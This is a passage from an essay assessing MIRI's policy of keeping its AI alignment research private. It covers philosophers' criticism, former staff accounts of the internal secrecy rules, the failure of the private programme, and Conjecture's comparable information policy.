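Someone raised a similar worry in Shlegeris's question-and-answer session. He was not persuaded by the criticisms he had read, from the philosophers William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz, and thought they had missed some of the motivation for the theory. But Schwarz had complained that the paper neglected earlier work by other philosophers, and Shlegeris guessed that such complaints were "completely legitimate".

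In the discussion that followed, one commenter identified a more basic misunderstanding, pointing out that philosophers usually present a decision theory as a criterion for whether a choice is rational, while AI researchers usually want a procedure for making choices. The criterion and the procedure can differ. Someone who accepts the causal criterion may still think it best to build a machine that takes only the closed box, because building it that way causes it to end up with more money. The MIRI paper presented its theory as a rival to the academic ones and described its subject as normative principles, so philosophers judged the theory as a criterion.

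A defender of MIRI's theory replied that the two questions are much closer than this suggests, and that some academic philosophers also judge decision theories by how well agents do when they follow them. But the defender agreed that the paper explained its place in the literature badly, and said MIRI "just isn't very good at dialoguing with philosophers" and had too many competing priorities to put in the effort.

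The paper came out before the policy, so secrecy did not cause any of this. The person who questioned Shlegeris likewise observed that MIRI went private only after an interview in which the philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed academics' scepticism towards such theories. Secrecy also did not stop anyone at MIRI from reading philosophy journals. Linda reported that someone there had said he almost never read other people's work, which would be an obstacle under any publication policy.

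However, MIRI heard about its misreading only because it had published the paper. If a private result contained the same kind of mistake, only colleagues would read it, and they would probably have read and skipped the same things. This is a stronger argument against secrecy than Larks's guess that isolation had increased, because it holds even if MIRI's researchers read as widely as before.

MIRI asked Larks to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, had recently accepted its paper *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The acceptance is good evidence that philosophers could take MIRI's decision theory seriously. But although the journal accepted the paper after the 2018 policy began, Soares had written it with an academic philosopher, Ben Levinstein, before the policy, and they had made it public in 2017.

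How much outside correction MIRI lost also depends on how much it had been getting. The commenter who remembered the Puerto Rico papers thought outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work when it was open, and doubted that critics such as Christiano and Dai would ever have proved that the research could not work. The commenter also believed that MIRI's senior researchers were still talking to a few outsiders, including Christiano, about as much as before.

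The decision theory case suggests that this view undervalues criticism that doesn't refute a theory. Schwarz persuaded Shlegeris that the paper had overlooked relevant work, though not that the theory was wrong. A few careful readers can point out such omissions, and MIRI needed them more if most of academia was ignoring it.

The same commenter doubted that MIRI had lost much scrutiny but thought secrecy was "pretty bad" for public discussion. The commenter wrote that people worried about existential risk had noticed good reasons to keep quiet but were not planning for how public discussion would work once they had stopped saying what they thought. The commenter expected that, as a result, fewer surprisingly good things would happen and long-term coordination would suffer.

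Outsiders also lose the chance to learn from failed approaches. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complained that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried, or how and why it had failed. Yudkowsky had linked to some papers on building an AI that accepts correction, which he considered failures, but the post's author knew of no detailed post-mortems from him or MIRI, so outsiders could not check whether an approach was unsound or had only been badly carried out. Failed approaches are often safer to publish than successful ones, although a method that fails to make AI safe might still make it more capable.

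### Secrecy between colleagues

Soares had defended the policy partly by arguing that researchers could think and talk freely with one another if what they said stayed within MIRI. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, described something very different.

Taylor wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive about research while she was there, and that she learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. She and other researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague might then have to reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

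Her account overlaps with the start of the private programme in 2017 but ends before the 2018 announcement, so it is not evidence of how MIRI worked under the formal policy. If it is accurate, however, one of MIRI's early secrecy rules worked against the benefit Soares later claimed for secrecy.

People disputed the accuracy of Taylor's account. In a comment on her second post, published in December 2021, Soares wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He addressed only the places where she had cited him personally, and was not sure he had identified the right conversations. Another commenter concluded, from how often people said she had misunderstood them, that her summaries of what others had said were probably wrong.

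Taylor acknowledged that nobody remembers events from several years ago perfectly. She said, apparently about the rule against asking, that she specifically remembered hearing of it at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and arguing against it, but she granted that not everyone remembered it. An instruction is easier to recall correctly than the tone of a private conversation, so Soares's general complaint casts less doubt on this claim than on some of Taylor's others. The claim still rests mainly on one person's recollection.

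Readers on LessWrong also argued about whether such a rule would make sense. One said it seemed "nuts", because the point of keeping secrets from the world was to give people who understood the alignment problem an advantage, and they would lose it if they needed permission to talk to each other. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely limit information to those who need it, because even trustworthy people sometimes let things slip and do less damage if they know less.

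A third reader defended the policy by arguing that an organisation should put secrecy rules in place early and accept some inconvenience while it finds their faults, because it may be too late or too risky to start designing them once it knows it has a dangerous secret.

This is a good argument for having some rule early, but not for this one. Taylor answered that the ban on asking concealed only who was working on a secret project, and knowing that would hardly help anyone build an AI. MIRI could have let researchers say they had a secret project without describing it. Another reader suspected that many researchers had chosen a simple habit of silence over working out what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the rule had been compulsory.

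Logical induction suggests that MIRI could protect a sensitive result without restricting its own researchers so tightly. According to the commenter on Larks's review, MIRI spent almost six months deciding whether to release it. Taylor had worked on it and considered it among her best research. The team evidently developed the idea together while outsiders knew nothing about it.

Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. By her account, they argued that serious discussion of the question among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, would make advanced AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

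MIRI's 2017 strategy had given its researchers' combined estimate, so the objection can hardly have been to publishing dates. The worry was more likely about the arguments, because an explanation of why AGI is near might point to the methods most likely to produce it. But readers need the arguments to find mistakes in a forecast. Another participant in these debates listed the disadvantages of keeping the arguments private: safety researchers are more likely to misjudge how long they have and to choose less relevant projects, they waste time working out the same arguments separately, and AI researchers outside the field have less reason to take their warnings seriously.

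## What became of the private research and how the policy has been judged since

Jack Clark told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's decision was useful if only because it would give the community data about the consequences. MIRI has not released most of that data. Outsiders know that the main private programme wound down after nearly four years, and have a few progress reports and some recollections from people who worked at MIRI.

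### From steady progress to failure

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), which announced the policy, revealed a little about the method. It said that all the new approaches used high-level abstractions to reason about the systems the team was building. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and often thought about it in terms of type theory, which sorts a language's expressions into types so that a computer can catch many errors before a program runs.

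In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years, slightly more than Shlegeris's figures had suggested, and that a ninth would start in February. Soares wrote that progress had been slower than expected but steady, meaning that he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would spend hours on something they could not do, then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. For example, they might notice that order theory (the mathematics of relations such as "less than or equal to") was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed by the slow pace, but he thought the team was on a productive track and expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

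A year later, MIRI reported limited progress. Soares explained that the project had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the underlying theory, and some of the researchers stayed on to try to rescue the projects.

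Soares named three possible causes: MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the domain might be too difficult, or the theory might be flawed. He did not know which it was. He did not mention secrecy, though it could have contributed to poor execution or a flawed theory, since a closed team has fewer people to point out its mistakes.

His 2019 report shows how little evidence the team had to guide its work. The main sign of progress he described was a feeling of growing clarity, which was a poor predictor of results. The feeling may have been accurate, but researchers can understand a problem better every week and still be nowhere near solving it.

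Several researchers left as MIRI moved away from the work that had suited them, and Larks reported a year later that most of the engineers had gone. Edward Kmett, a Haskell programmer and former MIRI researcher, became head of software at Groq, which makes AI hardware. Nothing suggests that he or anyone else took a secret with them, but many of the people who knew the results MIRI meant to keep inside the organisation now worked outside it.

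MIRI gave the 2017 programme some smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for better plans. Malo Bourgon, who had become its chief executive, then wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had proved more receptive to its warnings than it expected. Neither reason concerned the decision to keep research private. By December 2024, MIRI still supported some alignment research but thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024).

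### Whether the rule still applies

MIRI does not appear to have withdrawn the rule. In its 2020 report, it announced its retreat from the main private effort and added that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after the 2018 announcement, described the rule as current. The post noted that OpenAI had also stopped publishing details of its work, and raised the concern that independent safety researchers might no longer know enough to be useful.

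The latest statement on the policy is from December 2025, when Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, answered questions about MIRI's fundraiser. He wrote that MIRI had adopted a "closed-by-default" stance on research years earlier, and did not suggest that it had ended. The policy probably covers much less than it used to, because MIRI has said it does a small amount of in-house technical alignment research, and most of its other work, such as a draft treaty and a bestselling book, is useful only if people read it.

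MIRI does not appear to have released the private research. In 2020 Soares described it as an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. That description adds almost nothing to the themes he had listed in 2018.

Sabien was replying to a critic who wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. The critic accepted that some projects might be too dangerous to describe, and in those cases asked for details such as the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still running. Sabien answered that MIRI published no exhaustive lists because it wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one in full, not because it feared speeding up AI, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI".

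That is close to what Larks had concluded in 2018, though the reason is different. Soares had defended secrecy as protection against a hazard, whereas Sabien was defending the freedom not to account for each project, which an organisation could want even if all its research were harmless. MIRI already knew that some donors would stay away. Its *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several had objected to the policy or felt they could no longer evaluate the work.

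### Later verdicts

Larks wrote in his 2021 review that the secret programme's failure did not significantly change his opinion of MIRI, because he had never given the programme much credit. He still saw strong arguments for nondisclosure and still found that it made MIRI very difficult to evaluate. His reaction is consistent, but it is weak evidence about the policy, because he had expected so little from the programme that its failure was unlikely to change his view.

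Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata in 2021, was harsher. She thought MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She had left MIRI in 2017 and had seen little of the private work even then, so she was inferring its quality. She also acknowledged that disillusionment might have made her exaggerate the change. Someone else disagreed with much of her comment but also felt that MIRI had lost something important around 2017.

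Her point about publications seems too strong. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Kosoy and Alex Appel published infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among your hypotheses. Larks called Garrabrant's 2021 work on inferring the order of causes and effects excellent.

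MIRI was therefore publishing research that outsiders admired while its main private programme was failing. The two programmes differed in much more than secrecy, so their results are a poor test of open against closed research. The private one employed engineers to look for a new basis for AI, which was much more ambitious than the published work of analysing agents on paper.

In his 2025 comments, Sabien called agent foundations and MIRI's book "slam dunks" and described "the research push of 2020/2021" as absolutely the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. He presumably meant the last phase of the 2017 programme, though his dates are a little late for it. The research may have been worth attempting even though it failed, but judging that requires knowing how likely it was to succeed and how much success would have been worth, and MIRI has not published an estimate of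 either.

Sabien also thought that MIRI's private estimates of its projects' chances were pretty well calibrated. The closest thing to a public estimate for this programme is Soares's 2019 expectation of exciting results before long, which was wrong. One miss doesn't refute Sabien's claim, but outsiders have no better evidence to test it with.

### A later team under similar rules

*Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) contains the most detailed criticism from inside MIRI. Kwa belonged to a small team, separate from the 2017 programme, that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. The team studied idealised forms of goal-directed thinking, and Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with what it produced.

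Soares would not tell the team most of his detailed models, because the models were too close to insights about capabilities. He thought the team members could do without them if they were good at research. Members needed his permission to repeat his ideas outside the project but could share their own at their discretion. In practice the two were hard to separate, because the purpose of the project was to absorb his way of thinking. Before sharing anything, members would have had to work out at length which ideas had come from which, and this discouraged them from sharing at all.

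Eventually the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if somebody had raised them before. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to offer many easy discoveries.

Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious. Because a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, Kwa suggested working in public until the results became impressive, then going private. This would give a team outside criticism early, while it could still change direction easily. The suggestion does not address Soares's worry that a raw idea might help somebody build dangerous AI years later, when it would be too late to retract it.

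The team had other problems besides secrecy. Its members had little research experience, and they saw Soares for about one week in six. Kwa thought access to all of Soares's models would probably have helped but was not sure. Another team member objected to the general tone of the account.

### What the failure says about secrecy

Most ambitious research fails, so one failure can tell us very little about the effect of secrecy. Suppose a programme like MIRI's would fail 90% of the time in the open. Someone who gives even odds to two hypotheses, that secrecy makes no difference and that it halves the chance of success, should expect failure with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.95 under the second. After seeing a failure, the probability of the harmful hypothesis is

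0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51%.

Secrecy could have done enormous damage and the outcome would hardly show it. The numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any project that was unlikely to succeed.

The outcome counts somewhat more against the view that secrecy would help a great deal. If that view is that secrecy would raise the chance of success from 10% to 30%, the same calculation lowers its probability from 50% to about 44%. Soares had argued that MIRI would reach the critical insights sooner in private, but he later reported that it was moving too slowly. Open research might have been slower still, but nobody ran an open version to compare.

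Whether outside readers would have found the problem sooner depends on which of Soares's three causes was the real one. If the theory was flawed, a capable reader might have spotted the flaw, and Kwa's conversation with Shlegeris shows how quickly this can happen. If MIRI carried out the work badly, finished papers would have revealed less, because they leave out many management and engineering mistakes. If the domain was too hard, readers could have said so, but MIRI already knew that it was hard and had decided to try anyway. Soares could not choose between these explanations after almost four years, which is a reason to want a second opinion, though he could have asked for one in confidence.

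MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure. Outsiders could not have discovered it, and a charlatan of the kind Larks feared would have kept reporting steady progress. But donors cannot judge from the announcement whether the work was worth paying for, and other researchers can learn almost nothing from it. Anyone now looking for an alternative to gradient descent cannot know which routes MIRI tried or why it gave them up. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* made this complaint, and MIRI's announcement does not resolve it.

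MIRI may have had a reason to say so little. If Soares still had some hope for the theory, he presumably still thought it might be dangerous. But MIRI could still publish the sort of facts the critic asked for in 2025, since the number of hours spent on a project would not help anybody build an AI.

### The hazard in hindsight

Soares granted in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to affect capabilities. That condition now looks more likely to have held, because the strongest AI systems today came from scaling up deep learning. Bourgon wrote that after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some people at MIRI found it more plausible that humanity could build world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. An alternative to gradient descent still at the experimental stage in 2020 would probably have made little difference to the companies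 building these systems.

Secrecy probably prevented less harm than MIRI feared, but that does not make the caution unreasonable in 2018. MIRI's researchers disagreed then about how soon AGI would arrive, and many took seriously the possibility that it was decades away and would need new ideas. A precaution against something that has a fair chance of happening can be sensible even if it never happens. Outsiders also don't know what the private work contained. Some of it might have improved deep learning if published, in which case the lack of visible harm would be partly due to the secrecy.

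MIRI's caution became harder to defend in later years. By Soares's argument, the danger from publishing falls as AGI gets closer, and MIRI's estimates of the time left were getting shorter. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The programme's failure should also have lowered the danger, because an approach its leaders no longer expect to work is less likely to transform AI, though part of it might still be useful. These changes were reasons to reconsider what could be released, but MIRI has not said whether it did.

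One possible answer is a fear at MIRI, described by Kwa, that the whole way of thinking Soares and Yudkowsky shared was useful for both alignment and capabilities, and could spread through alignment researchers to OpenAI. That danger would remain even if deep learning became the dominant approach, because OpenAI could apply a better way of thinking to deep learning. But it is much vaguer than the danger from a particular result, and Kwa did not think there was enough evidence for it.

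### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, a newer alignment company, shared MIRI's worry and published most of its internal policy, except the details of its information security. The policy applies only to information that might advance AGI capabilities. It classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only particular groups may know about a private one. Each has a document listing who has access and what they may tell others. A coordinator, at first the company's head, knows about every project and settles disputes. New projects start as secret if they could conceivably advance capabilities.

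Conjecture limited access within the company because secrets become harder to keep as more people know them. If each of 30 people independently has a 95% chance of leaking nothing, the chance that nothing leaks is only 21%.

Conjecture's policy would meet some of the objections to MIRI's rule. It allows staff to tell each other that they are working on a secret project, which Taylor said her colleagues at MIRI could not do. Conjecture also planned to discuss the policy with everyone each quarter and check that the access lists were up to date. Larks had wondered whether MIRI had forgotten about something it withheld in 2010. Quarterly checks make this less likely, although the policy does not require Conjecture to reconsider whether old secrets should stay secret.

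Conjecture's policy lets a private project become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, for this role. The outsiders' review protects against publishing too much but not against keeping too much secret, because work that nobody proposes to release may never reach them. The policy allows, but does not require, secret projects to include an outsider on the access list, who could criticise the work much earlier.

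A potential funder would learn how Conjecture handles its secrets, but not whether the secret research is any good. Conjecture's researchers would also lose some of the freedom that Soares wanted for his own researchers, since they may discuss a secret project only with the people on its list. They are supposed to do this aloud rather than in writing where possible. Avoiding written records makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves little for anyone to read if a secret project fails.
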